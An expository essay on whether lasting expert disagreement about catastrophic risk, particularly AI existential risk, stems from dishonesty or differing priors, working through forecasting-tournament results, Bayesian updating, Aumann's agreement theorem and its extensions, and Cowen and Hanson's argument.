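# Whether persistent expert disagreement about catastrophic risk reflects dishonesty or differing priors

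## What experts disagree about, and the two explanations on offer

Experts on catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and long discussion does not always narrow the gap. One of the widest measured gaps comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023. Twenty-two participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other, a ratio of about 170. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the figures are not representative of experts in general. Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who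 puts the chance at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

There are two main explanations for a disagreement that persists after this much contact. One is that somebody is being dishonest. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend a version of this in which a dishonest person need not lie, but rests his view mainly on a breach of standards of rationality that he professes and applies to others. They argue from the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same starting probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. The other explanation is that the parties started from different probabilities and reasoned properly from there. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, calls the theorem's assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic.

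Researchers who have watched such debates take both explanations seriously. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier, larger tournament in which specialists and generalists argued for four months without either side changing the other's views much. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability, and less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. But people who follow those rules from different starting points can also end up disagreeing widely, so lasting disagreement alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

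### What counts as a catastrophe, and who counts as an expert

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity, but researchers need a more precise definition. In the earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the threshold for catastrophe. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

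An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. For the 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined such a collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. A disaster that killed nine people in ten but left a society able to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential.

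Experts are harder to identify when the events in question are ones nobody has seen. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they can check their forecasts the next day, but people who estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 do not. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that feedback on accuracy in this field is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

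Studies therefore rely on two substitutes for a record of predicting catastrophes. One is knowledge of a relevant subject. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who work on existential risk. The other is a record on easier questions. Superforecasters are generalists whose measured accuracy comes from short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics.

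Both substitutes have weak points. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in 2022, later wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores on the 38 tournament questions that have since been resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, which is some reason to call both groups experts, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so a good short-run record does not yet show which side to believe about 2100.

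### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

The 20% in the 2023 project cannot be a frequency, because the century happens only once. It is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly a person expects a claim to be true. Betting gives the number a meaning: someone with a degree of belief of 20% regards 20 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the claim is true. (Nobody could collect on extinction, of course. The bet only defines the number.)

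A person's prior is the probability that he gives a claim before taking the evidence in question into account, and his posterior is the probability that he gives it afterwards. The step from one to the other is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of the evidence is its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then one multiplication:

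posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose Anna and Ben both learn of evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Anna's prior is 10%, so her odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Ben's prior is 1%, so his odds go from 1/99 to 4/99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 4%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the evidence appears in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. Out of 1,000 cases, Anna expects the claim to be true in 100 and false in 900. The evidence appears in 80 of the true cases and 180 of the false ones, so the claim is true in 80 of the 260 cases with the evidence, or about 31%. Ben expects the claim to be true in 10 cases and false in 990. The evidence appears in 8 of the true cases and 198 of the false ones, so for him the claim is true in 8 of 206,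 or about 4%.

Neither of them has made a mistake. They agree about what the evidence is and how strong it is, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 27. Anna's odds were 11 times Ben's before the evidence and are still 11 times Ben's after it. This holds for any evidence whose strength they agree on, because it multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. The medians of 20% and 0.12% are odds of about 0.25 and 0.0012. To raise their median to 20%, the sceptics would need evidence roughly 200 times as likely in a world where AI is going to cause the catastrophe as in one where it is not.

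"Prior" is a relative term, because the posterior from last year's evidence is the prior for this year's. When two experts enter a debate with different priors, part of the difference may come from material only one of them has read, which they could in principle share. The hard case is any difference that would remain after they had shared all of it.

People can also disagree about the Bayes factor. If Anna and Carl both start at 10%, and Carl thinks the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false, Carl stays at 10% while Anna goes to 31%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar disagreement in 2023. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. People come to the debate with beliefs about how far to trust a kind of argument, so a dispute about Bayes factors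 can turn out to be a dispute about priors.

### Five sources of disagreement

Different priors are only one of the things that can put two estimates far apart. The others are words, values, information and motives.

The first thing to check is the wording of the question, because it is the easiest. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI causing the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of an existential catastrophe, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32. The choice of outcome therefore explains some of the original gap, though most people would still call 32% against 1% a very large disagreement.

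Disagreements over values can look like disagreements about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares two podcast guests' views on AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, points to measured reductions in loneliness. Andrew Huberman does not contest the measurements, but he prefers human company and doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the same kind of good. Values should affect how people respond to a probability, but not their estimate of it. People can also disagree about a probability without disagreeing about policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such mass death call for the same policy, since both are far too high.

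Information differs when one person knows something the other does not. In Field's survey, the AI experts who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, like self-preservation. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that information drives the estimates, because only 111 of the 1,090 people Field approached replied, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

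The two groups in the 2023 project also had different priors. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid end of humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Both observations are reasonable, and participants could know both and still disagree about which one applies to AI.

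A view is motivated when a person holds or states it because it is welcome or useful to him. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a crude example, a company that pays a scientist to oppose the expert consensus because acceptance of the best science would cut its profits. It also mentions scientists who defend their own theories at all costs against new results. These scientists may be quite sincere. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people form beliefs partly because those beliefs are welcome or useful, usually without noticing.

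Koçak and colleagues tried to estimate which of the five matter most in the dispute over AI. They used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, and looked for the points where the two lines of argument diverge. On existential risk, beliefs about causes made up 40% of the basic points of difference, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and language models did the sorting, but the result fits the 2023 project, where changing the wording removed only part of the gap.

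If words and values explain little of the disagreement, then information, priors and motives have to explain most of it. The podcast study cannot separate these three, and it makes no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. A belief that AI will advance gradually could come from any of them. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of reading and discussion should have removed a good part of the difference in information, though not all of it, since some participants had studied the subject for years. That leaves mostly priors, motives or some mixture of them to explain the remaining disagreement, and priors and motives correspond roughly to the two explanations.

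### Why the answer matters to an outsider

Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe but cannot work through the arguments herself. If the gap exists because one party is dishonest, in Cowen and Hanson's sense or the ordinary one, she should discount that party. Her estimate of the risk would then be 0.12% if she disregarded the worried group and 20% if she disregarded the sceptics.

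If the gap comes from priors, she cannot resolve it by checking anyone's sincerity. Both parties may have handled the evidence correctly, so she has to judge the priors themselves. In the AI case, she would have to ask whether the arrival of highly capable machines is more like the arrival of earlier technologies, which changed the world slowly, or more like the arrival of humans among the large mammals.

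Outsiders are biased when they choose between such explanations. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) reports a survey in which Americans rated possible causes of scientific disputes. The causes fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. Respondents' attitudes and worldviews seemed to influence their ratings more than their knowledge or skill did. Political ideology and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories affected the ratings mainly through how credible people found science. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that people who distrusted scientists gave every proposed cause a higher rating. The disputes concerned topics such as dietary salt, nanotechnology and dark matter, and the pattern may be different for extinction. Still, anyone sure that one camp is dishonest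 should at least ask whether they disliked that camp before they heard its estimate.

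## The agreement theorem and what it assumes

Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem in a four-page paper, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither has told the other what he saw. Aumann published the result with some hesitation, because the proof is trivial once the right definitions are in place. The most important definition is that of common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than it sounds.

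### Common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, though each may think he is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the teacher will be late again. The others learn nothing new about the teacher, but the lateness now becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

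Aumann made this precise with a list of possible states of the world. Each state fully describes how things might be, including what each person has learned. A person's information divides the list into cells, and this division is called his information partition. He knows which cell contains the true state, but he cannot tell which state in that cell is the true one.

In a simple example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and a claim that is true only in states 3 and 4. Ann's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1. Ann knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is true in one of those three, so her posterior is 1/3. Bob knows the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his posterior is 1/2.

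Ann and Bob disagree, even though each can work out the other's posterior. Ann sees that Bob must be in his cell {1,2,3,4}. Bob cannot tell whether Ann is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but her posterior would be 1/3 in either. Their disagreement does not contradict the theorem, because their posteriors are not yet common knowledge. As far as Bob can tell, the state might be 4. If it were, Ann would think it might be 5, and in state 5 Bob's posterior would be 0. So Bob does not know that Ann knows his posterior.

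To test whether a fact is common knowledge, we start with the true state, add every state that Ann cannot tell apart from it, then add every state that Bob cannot tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating until no new states are added. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the resulting set. In the example, the set grows from {1,2,3} to {1,2,3,4}, then to the first six states, the first eight, and finally all nine. Ann's posterior is 1/3 in six of the nine states and 0 in the other three, so her posterior is not common knowledge.

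### Why the posteriors must be equal

Suppose every pupil in a school belongs to one class and one sports team. If 30% of the pupils in every class wear glasses, then 30% of the school does. It cannot also be true that 40% of the pupils in every team wear glasses, because then 40% of the school would.

Aumann's proof is the same argument with states in place of pupils. The school is the set S that the test for common knowledge produces. The classes are Ann's cells, the teams are Bob's cells, and the pupils with glasses are the states in which the claim A is true.

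1. S consists of whole cells of Ann's, because the test brought in every state that she could not tell apart from one already in the set. It consists of whole cells of Bob's for the same reason.
2. Ann's posterior is common knowledge, so it is the same number, q, in each of her cells inside S. For every such cell C, P(A and C) = q × P(C).
3. Adding this up over all her cells in S gives P(A and S) = q × P(S). So q is the probability of A given S.
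4. The same steps show that Bob's posterior, r, is also the probability of A given S. Ann and Bob have the same prior P, so q = r.

The common prior comes in at the last step. If the priors differed, Ann and Bob would be taking percentages of two different schools.

A similar result holds for bets. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of the work that followed Aumann's, describe a proof that it cannot be common knowledge between two people with a common prior that both expect to profit from a bet with each other. (This assumes that they care only about their average winnings.)

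### How talking leads to agreement

Now let Ann and Bob take turns to announce their current posteriors, and nothing else. The true state is still 1.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
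| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob changed his estimate because he learned something new from Ann's second 1/3, though to someone who heard only the numbers it would seem that she had refused to move and he had given in. In state 4, Ann would have started with the cell {4,5,6}, used Bob's 1/2 to rule out 5 and 6, and become certain of the claim. She repeated 1/3 instead, so Bob could rule out state 4. Ann learned nothing new from Bob's 1/2, but it was necessary, because without it Bob could have learned nothing from her repeated 1/3.

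An old puzzle illustrates the same point. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a version in which a hundred children all have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead but his own. Their teacher repeatedly asks them to stand up if they know that they are muddy, and nobody does. Then she announces that at least one of them is muddy, which every child could already see. After that, each request at which nobody stands gives the children some information, and at the hundredth they all stand. In the simplest case, with two muddy children, each thinks that if his own forehead were clean, the other would have stood at the first request, so both stand at the second.

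In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that this kind of conversation always ends in agreement when the two people share a prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells. Each announcement either rules out some states or changes nothing, and a finite partition can become finer only finitely many times. When no announcement can rule out anything more, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

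They also proved that for any number n, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite exchange of estimates can be the start of a rational conversation between people with a common prior, provided that anyone who hears a claim of certainty agrees at once. So a transcript of two experts repeating 0.1% and 20% for eight weeks does not by itself prove that either is irrational.

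Two people can also agree without using everything they know. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Each answers 1/6 whatever he rolled, so they agree, but their answers reveal nothing about the rolls. If they told each other their numbers, they would know for certain whether they matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in the technical sense that, with probability 1, a single exchange of posteriors leads both people to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence. If the dice are slightly uneven, for example, the exact posterior reveals the number rolled. But this requires distinguishing 16.5% from 16.6%, and experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe usually give round numbers.

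Even an unrounded estimate can hide the evidence behind it. Aumann imagines two people who share a prior on which every degree of bias in a coin is equally likely. One who has seen a single toss land heads gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and so does one who has seen three heads and a tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, neither can tell how much weight the other's estimate deserves. The theorem still applies, because their common prior also covers the number of tosses, but the new posteriors are much harder to work out.

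Ann revises her estimate by working out what Bob must have seen to hold his view, not by splitting the difference or moving towards him as a courtesy. This is why two people who already agree can both change their minds. In an example from the same review, two people each see one of two tosses of a biased coin, without knowing whether they saw the same toss. Both start at 90% that the coin favours heads. When the first announces 90%, the second goes up to about 94%, because the first may have seen a different toss. The second then announces the new figure, and the first adopts it too.

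Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both start out 75% confident in a claim that is false. They run different experiments, exchange estimates and agree on 78%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions an agreed estimate is roughly correct.

### Nobody can publicly predict the direction of disagreement

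Robin Hanson proved that nobody can publicly expect the next figure in such a conversation to be higher or lower, on average, than the last, which is in some ways more surprising than the theorem itself. For an onlooker who shares the common prior and hears only the announcements, the last figure is always the average of what the other person might announce next. After Ann's first 1/3, for example, the onlooker knows that the state is one of the first six. Bob will announce 1/2 in four of these and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3. After Bob says 1/2, four states remain, and Ann will say 1/3 in three of them and 1 in the fourth, which averages 1/2.

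The result is about averages. The onlooker thinks Bob is twice as likely to come out above Ann as below her, but Bob would be further from her if he came out below.

The word "publicly" also matters. Ann privately knows that Bob is about to say 1/2, which is higher than her own figure. If she announced that she expected his figure to be higher, Bob could infer that she was in {1,2,3}, because in {4,5,6} she would expect his figure to average only 1/6. He would then say 1/3, and her prediction would fail. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson credits the result to Hanson but states a stronger version that also covers Ann's private expectation. The nine states are a counterexample to the stronger version, but the rest of Aaronson's argument about the length of conversations relies only on the public version.

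In an example of Aaronson's, Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice then says 90%. If the two have a common prior and reason perfectly, an onlooker should expect Bob's next figure to average 90%, whereas most people would expect him to go up to only 10% or 15%, out of respect for Alice. In most real disputes, anyone can predict that the sceptic will still be the more sceptical of the two after the next exchange, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail.

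### Almost common knowledge, and conversations of limited length

Real people are never completely sure what others believe, so a theorem that needed perfect common knowledge would have few uses. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief held with probability at least p. Two people's posteriors are common p-belief if the two are in a situation where, whenever it arises, both give probability at least p to being in it and at least p to the posteriors being what they are. If they also share a prior, their posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. At p = 95%, the posteriors can therefore be at most five percentage points apart.

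Common p-belief is still a demanding condition. It requires more than Ann being 95% sure of Bob's estimate, Bob being 95% sure that she is, and so on indefinitely. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) proves that an event can pass every step of this kind with probability close to 1 and yet never be common p-belief, even for values of p not much above one half.

Aaronson proved that the time needed to reach agreement does not explain real disagreement between honest people, though he had suspected that it did. He counts two people as agreeing when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. With a tolerance of ten percentage points and δ = 10%, that is at most 1,000 messages.

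The proof tracks the average, over all states, of the square of a person's estimate. This average is low when the person knows little, because his estimates then stay close to the prior in every state, and it grows as his estimates spread out towards 0 and 1. Until the two people agree in Aaronson's sense, each message makes the listener's average square exceed the speaker's by more than δε². Since the average can never exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases. In the nine-state conversation, the speaker's average square is 2/27, then 3/27, then 4/27, and then 4/27 again, and the conversation ends when this average stops rising.

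An exact estimate could take any number of digits to write down, so Aaronson also devised a version with messages of only two bits. Each person reports whether his estimate is well above, well below or close to the one an onlooker would have. The number of messages again grows as 1/(δε²), though the constant in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. These figures are upper limits. The best lower limit he could prove for every possible method of conversation grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so agreement may be much quicker. However, agreement within the upper limits is guaranteed only with probability 1 − δ, and Aaronson points out in *The Communication Cost of Agreement* that it is easy to construct cases in which the simple exchange of estimates takes far longer.

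The probability 1 − δ also comes from the prior that the two people share, which could be wrong. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), which builds on Aaronson's work, therefore describes the prior as common and correct. If the shared prior is mistaken, the true state may be one that both people thought almost impossible, and then it is hard to prove anything about how soon they will agree.

A perfect reasoner also has to keep track of every possible state, which people with limited computing power cannot do. Aaronson gave a procedure by which two limited reasoners can imitate perfect ones so well that nobody reading the transcript could tell the difference. Its running time does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). That expression equals a billion for a ten-point tolerance and δ = 10%, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

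Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents who want to reason perfectly from a common prior but make errors because they cannot do the calculations. He assumes they agree that their estimates satisfy some easily checked consistency conditions, and proves that they can agree to disagree about a subject only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. An average error is the same number in every state of the world, so private information about the world is irrelevant to it. If two such agents openly disagree about the risk of a pandemic, their dispute is fundamentally about the size of the mistakes in their estimates, and private knowledge about viruses would not justify it.

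### What the approximate results allow for small probabilities

Monderer and Samet, Neeman, and Aaronson all state their bounds on disagreement in percentage points. This is reasonable for estimates in the middle of the scale, where 45% and 50% are nearly the same opinion, but not for catastrophic risks. Two people with estimates of 0.1% and 5% differ by less than five points, so they agree by a ten-point standard, even though one thinks the catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the other does.

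A little doubt can produce such a gap. Suppose Bob has run a test for some danger, and he and Ann have a common prior over 1,000 equally likely cases. In 50 of the cases the danger is real and the test detects it. In the other 950 the test finds nothing, and the danger is real in one of them. Bob's test has found nothing, so his estimate is 1 in 950, or about 0.1%. Ann hasn't heard the result, so hers is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%. She is 95% sure that Bob's estimate is 0.1%, and he is certain of hers, so the two estimates are common 95%-belief. The gap is just under five points, within Neeman's bound, but Ann's estimate is about 48 times Bob's.

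Bob could close this gap by telling Ann his estimate, if she believed him. If she is only 95% sure that he is being candid, or that he ran the test properly, much of the gap could remain. An expert who thinks there is one chance in twenty that the other side has overlooked a real danger has enough reason to keep their estimate near 5%.

Aaronson's theorem has the same weakness. Suppose the common prior for a catastrophe is 0.5%. Each person's estimates must average out to that prior, so each can hold an estimate above 10% in at most 5% of cases. The two are therefore within ten points of each other in at least 90% of cases before they exchange any messages. This already meets the standard of agreement that can take up to 1,000 messages in general. The 10% of cases that the standard allows as exceptions could include every case in which the catastrophe will happen.

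The tolerance could be smaller, but the limit on the number of messages rises with the inverse square of the tolerance. Reducing it from ten percentage points to 0.1 multiplies the limit by 10,000. Leaving out the constant in the two-bit version, that takes the scale from about a thousand bits to about ten million. Even then, estimates of 0.12% and 0.02% would count as agreement, although one is six times the other. A determined group could exchange ten million bits, roughly the text of a long novel, in eight weeks. Including the constant would make the guaranteed figure thousands of times larger, but that figure is only an upper limit. The bound therefore gives experts much less assurance that they will agree about small risks, but it doesn't show that agreement would take an impossible amount of talk.

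### Four assumptions that Aumann did not state

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found a gap of another kind. Aumann's theorem mentions only a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors, but his proof also needs four other things to be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share;
- that both of them update on their evidence by the rules of probability;
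- that if either of them knows something, he knows that he knows it;
- that both of them update only on what is true.

The proof can fail even when all of these assumptions hold in the true state, because it averages over every state in the set S. S usually includes states that neither person thinks possible. For example, when the state is 1, neither Ann nor Bob thinks it could be 9. If someone would violate an assumption in any state in S, the average can be wrong. Lederman constructed a case for each assumption in which this happens.

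He shows the effect of doubt about the prior with an example of two agents, Evens and Odds, and six states. Evens regards all six as equally likely and learns only whether the state is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, so she always assigns probability 1/2 to the claim that the state is even-numbered. Odds learns only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. In the first three states Odds has the same prior as Evens, and in the last three his prior makes state 5 four times as likely as any other. He assigns the claim 1/3 in both cases. The two posteriors, 1/2 and 1/3, are therefore common knowledge whatever the state is. In state 1 the agents have the same prior and Odds knows this, but he does not know that Evens knows it. In another example, the agents have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they still disagree openly, at 2/3 and 1/2.

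In Lederman's example about updating, Arnheim and Diotima share an even prior over six states. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. Each then assigns a probability to the claim that the state is 1 or 6. Arnheim always gives it 1/3. Diotima correctly gives it 1/2 in states 1 and 2. In the other four states she should give it 1/4, but would mistakenly give it 1/2. In state 1, therefore, neither has made a mistake, yet it is common knowledge that their posteriors are 1/3 and 1/2. Arnheim cannot use Diotima's figure to work out what she has learned, because he cannot rule out state 3, in which she would have given the same figure by mistake.

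The assumption about knowing what one knows fails when perception is inexact. In Lederman's example, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. Whichever rectangle she sees, there is a group of rectangles she cannot rule out, and these groups overlap, unlike the classes in the school. Rectangles of middling size belong to several groups, so averaging over the groups counts them more than once. Clarisse always assigns a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the rectangle is one of the extreme ones. Walter, who sees nothing but knows how the experiment works, assigns it 5/8.

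The assumption about truth is probably the one that matters most in practice. Suppose Yes is certain of a true proposition but would be certain of it even if it were false, while Maybe allows that it might be false. Neither believes anything false, and each is sure what the other thinks, but Yes gives the proposition's denial a probability of 0 and Maybe gives it more than 0. The possibility that Yes is mistaken is enough to make them disagree. When the risk is small, that possibility can account for nearly all of Maybe's estimate. If Yes is certain that a catastrophe won't happen and Maybe gives Yes a 5% chance of being wrong, Maybe's estimate of the risk is 5%.

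Lederman wanted to defend the idea that evidence supports only one rational degree of belief. His examples show that two people can share a prior, reason correctly and still disagree openly, so open disagreement does not prove that their priors differ. The examples do not show that real experts are rational, because he assumes that scientists who have argued for decades can disagree rationally and sets aside the reply that some of them are irrational.

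### Which of these assumptions risk experts meet

The 2023 project on AI risk came closer to the theorem's conditions than most disputes. The organisers fixed the wording of the event, and the participants had eight weeks to find out what the other side believed. The medians of 20% and 0.12% are 19.9 points apart. Under Neeman's bound and Lederman's four assumptions, two individuals with a common prior could not differ by that much if their estimates were common p-belief for any p above about 80%. People who have argued for eight weeks probably reach that level. Uncertainty about what the opponents think is therefore unlikely to explain a gap this large, though it could easily explain one between 5% and 0.1%.

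The assumption of a common prior is more doubtful. The prior has to cover much more than the starting probability of a catastrophe. Aaronson points out that it would also fix how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is and how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. The two groups in 2023 differed on the weight of evidence, since the sceptics put less trust in long theoretical arguments. Unless the sceptics learned that distrust from experience the other group lacked, the two groups' priors differ. Whether rational people's priors may differ is a separate question.

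Experts hardly ever meet the condition that each side's good reasoning is common knowledge. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. But he also recognized that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias or of ignoring unwelcome information. Each camp in a dispute about extinction can easily believe this of the other, and either might be right.

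Experts also do not reason about each other as Ann and Bob do. When a sceptic hears a colleague say 20%, he usually asks for her arguments and judges them himself, rather than asking what she must have seen to arrive at that number. This is sensible, because nobody can carry out the full calculation, but it means that he gives the estimate itself little or no weight as evidence.

An open and lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one, and several of them can fail without any dishonesty. Each camp's easiest explanation is that the other has made a mistake. By Hanson's 2003 result, people who say this are disagreeing about who makes the larger errors, and each needs a reason to think that his own errors are not the larger ones.

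## The argument that lasting disagreement is dishonest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) ask whether people who disagree meet the standards by which they judge others, and tentatively conclude that mostly they do not. People who disagree openly usually think that the other side has made the larger mistake. Cowen and Hanson believe that most of them have no good reason to think so, and would see this at once if they were judging somebody else. Cowen and Hanson don't try to decide whether typical disagreements are rational, because that depends on which priors a rational person may have, which is very controversial.

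### What Cowen and Hanson mean by dishonest

A disagreement is dishonest in their sense when it exists mainly because the parties systematically break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. Suppose a manager criticises a colleague for trusting his own judgment over that of better-qualified engineers, then does the same thing a week later. The manager means what he says both times, but he is dishonest in the way a hypocrite is.

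Lying differs from this kind of dishonesty because a liar says what he does not believe. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which almost half of the sociologists who replied expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Nearly all of them must have been wrong, but there is no reason to think they were lying.

Self-deception means hiding from oneself the real reason for a belief. Cowen and Hanson think this is how most people avoid noticing that they break their own standards, but their definition of dishonesty doesn't require it. Someone who knows he overrates himself and still blames others for doing the same is also dishonest by that definition.

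People's beliefs can also serve goals other than truth. A salesman who believes in his product sells more of it, and a scientist with unreasonable hopes for a project may work harder. Cowen and Hanson suspect that such goals cause most disagreement. But indifference to truth is not enough to make someone dishonest. Someone who openly trusts himself more than others for no reason, and never criticises anyone else for doing the same, breaks no standard of his own. Cowen and Hanson tell such readers that the conclusion need not concern them. A person can therefore answer the charge of dishonesty by giving up his criticism of others, without changing his mind about anything else.

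### The argument step by step

1. Truth-seekers with a common prior do not knowingly disagree.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, and mostly say what they believe.
3. So either their priors differ or they are not seeking the truth.
4. The best explanation is that each person has a self-favouring prior, a belief held without evidence that he reasons better than others, and that accidents of mood and circumstance push people's opinions in different directions.
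5. People condemn such priors when they see them in others.
6. So typical disagreements break a standard that the parties themselves profess.

Cowen and Hanson illustrate the theory with two witnesses. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of nearby windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, she can reasonably trust her own impression more than his, but John should also trust hers more than his own. If they don't know whose eyes are better, they should pool what they know about that too.

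To see why the weights matter, suppose John's first impression is that the car is six years old and Mary's is that it is three, and each takes a weighted average of the two as a rough substitute for the full calculation. With equal weights, they both arrive at 4.5 years. If both give Mary's impression twice the weight of John's, they both arrive at 4. But if each gives their own impression three times the weight of the other's, John arrives at 5.25 and Mary at 3.75. Talking more about the car will not help them, because they disagree about whose impression deserves more weight.

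Aumann's theorem needs strong assumptions, but Cowen and Hanson argue that most of them can be relaxed. For example, John and Mary need not know each other's exact estimates of the car's age. They only need common knowledge that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's. Across all the states compatible with that common knowledge, both estimates must average out to the car's expected age. Since John's estimate is never lower than Mary's in those states, it can never be higher either, or his average would exceed hers.

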